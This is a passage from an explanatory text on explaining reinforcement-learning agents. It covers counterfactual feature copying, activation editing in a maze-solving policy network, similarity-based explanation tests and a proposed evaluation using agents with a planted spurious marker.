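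*DisCERN* (Wiratunga, Wijekoon and colleagues, 2021) sets the order in advance. It ranks the features with LIME or SHAP, two standard methods for estimating how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and copies them from most to least important. With $n$ differing features, this takes at most $n$ checks of the model, not counting the computation for LIME or SHAP, while the greedy search can take $n(n+1)/2$.

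Here is an invented example with the bullet, aliens and barrier from the start of this section. Let $b$ be the bullet's position in pixels to the right of the ship, and let $k$ be the number of aliens. Suppose the agent's margin for moving left over moving right is

$$m = 0.2\,b + 0.05\,k - 0.6$$

The holes in the barrier have no effect.

| State | Bullet $b$ | Aliens $k$ | Holes | Margin | Action |
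|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4 | 20 | 2 | 1.2 | left |
| Unlike neighbour | −6 | 16 | 5 | −1.0 | right |
| Query with the neighbour's bullet | −6 | 20 | 2 | −0.8 | right |
| Query with the neighbour's aliens | 4 | 16 | 2 | 1.0 | left |
| Query with the neighbour's holes | 4 | 20 | 5 | 1.2 | left |

The greedy search tries all three copies, picks the bullet because it lowers the margin most, and stops because that one change is enough. The explanation is that the agent would have moved right if the bullet had been on the other side. The aliens also influence the agent slightly, and could have changed its action if the margin had been 0.1 instead of 1.2.

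Copying changes in a fixed order can produce a counterfactual with more changes than it needs. If LIME mistakenly ranked the aliens first, the program would copy them, which would not change the action, then copy the bullet and stop with two changes. A sensible extra step is to undo each copied change in turn and leave it undone if the agent still chooses the target action.

An agent usually has more than two actions, so a partly copied state may lead to a third action, and the search should stop only when the network selects the target action. The search is guaranteed to succeed only if the network selects the target action in the retrieved state. If the recorded action was random, even copying the whole state might not change the decision.

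Copying pixels one by one would be a bad idea. The Space Invaders agent receives 25,600 numbers as input, so the greedy search could need about 328 million runs of the network for one query. Most intermediate pictures would also be impossible in the game, with half an alien in one place and half in another. If such a picture changed the action, the cause might be the broken alien rather than its new position.

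The unit copied therefore has to be an object. A simulator or an edit to the game's memory can move an alien and redraw the scene correctly. Atrey and colleagues note that one can sometimes make the same change by editing the image, though this is more tedious. Editing the image is manageable for a bullet on a black background but much harder for overlapping objects.

### Editing the activations

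Another option is to change the activations inside the network rather than the game. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using an agent that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

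About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By looking at these grids, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high activations where the cheese was. At this stage, they knew only that the channels encoded the cheese's position.

To find out whether the agent used this information, they replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from a different maze. They then checked the agent's most probable action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, this action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the choice mainly through the cheese's position, although the 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

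They then changed one of 32,768 activations, setting it to +5.5 at a point in one channel's grid that corresponded to a location without cheese. The agent often went to that location and ignored the real cheese.

Closeness in the embedding may show only that the network encodes the cheese's position. Changing the activations while keeping the maze the same shows that the later layers respond to those activations.

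The edits didn't draw the agent to every chosen location, and moving the actual cheese was more effective than editing all 11 channels. Mini and colleagues conclude that other parts of the network also track the cheese. An edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that an agent ignores an object, because information about the object may still influence the action through other parts of the network. Moving the object in the game changes the information in all of these parts at once.

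An unusually large activation can also produce behaviour that never occurs in normal play. Activations taken from another real state, such as the retrieved one, are less likely to do this. One could copy a single channel's activations from the retrieved state into the query and see whether the action changes.

This is most informative in an earlier layer. In the 256-number embedding just before the action head, the effect of copying activation $i$ follows directly from the weights:

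$$\Delta_i = (w_{a,i} - w_{a',i})(z_i - z'_i)$$

These 256 effects add up exactly to the difference in margin between the two states. They show which activations account for the different action, but each activation may combine information about many objects, so the effects don't show which object was responsible.

### A proposed test with a planted flaw

These experiments can check one explanation at a time. To find out whether retrieval is a good way to explain agents, researchers would have to test it on agents whose flaws they already know and compare it with simpler ways to search the same record.

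Existing studies cover parts of such a test. Olson and colleagues planted a flaw in an agent, but they compared retrieval only with their own generator. Huber and colleagues gave their agents different rewards, which they consider a more natural way to create a known difference than hiding part of the screen. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes a test in which classifiers learn to rely on a known misleading signal. The researchers score how closely each explanation matches that signal and ask users in a blinded study whether they can detect it.

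Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, tested the distances themselves, again on classifiers. They ranked training examples by closeness to a query, once with a trained network and once with an untrained one. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the distance doesn't reflect what the network learned. L2 distance in the last hidden layer passed this test, while L2 distance across all hidden layers together failed. Distance between raw inputs always fails because it doesn't involve the network.

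Passing the test shows only that training changed the neighbours, not that they became more informative. In another test, Hanawa and colleagues merged several kinds of image into each class. The nearest image was of the same kind as the query 63% of the time when distance was measured in the last layer, and 64% when it was measured on raw inputs.

No published study appears to have combined a planted flaw in an agent with these comparisons. The following design is a proposal.

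Researchers can test a conclusion by planting a flaw in some agents. In Space Invaders, they can add a small marker to the edge of the screen, with two possible positions. For one group of agents, the marker's position indicates the better direction to dodge whenever a bullet is overhead and is random at other times. For a control group, it is always random. If the marker always determined the action, the test would be too easy, because nearly every state with a different action would have a different marker, whichever distance the search used.

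To confirm the conclusion, the experimenter moves only the marker in a large sample of states with a bullet overhead. The action should change often in the first group and almost never in the control group. The experimenter excludes agents that don't fit this pattern, because training doesn't guarantee that an agent will use the marker.

One test is to compare several searches that use the same record, query states and target actions, with the trained agent's preferred actions as labels. One search measures distance in the trained embedding, another in the embedding of an untrained network with the same design, and a third between the pixels of the four input frames. A random state with the target action serves as the weakest baseline.

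**Score the pairs.** For each pair, change every differing object separately and calculate

$$\text{yield} = \frac{\text{objects that change the action to the target by themselves}}{\text{objects that differ}}$$

In the three-feature example, the yield is one third. The test can also record how often the marker differs between the two states. If the network doesn't encode the marker, it will differ in about half of the control pairs, so a changed marker in one picture is weak evidence.

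One test is to show each participant pairs from one agent and ask whether the agent relies on something it shouldn't, and if so, on what. Half of the agents should come from the control group, since otherwise someone who always answers "yes" would appear to be good at finding flaws. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% correct answers, the study would need about 90 people for each kind of search.

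The untrained network may be hard to outperform, since the random network that Anand and colleagues tested already encoded a good deal about object positions. If the untrained network helps people as much as the trained one, the benefit probably comes from a convenient compression of the screen and not from what the agent learned. If pixel distance works equally well, there is little reason to use the embedding for this purpose.
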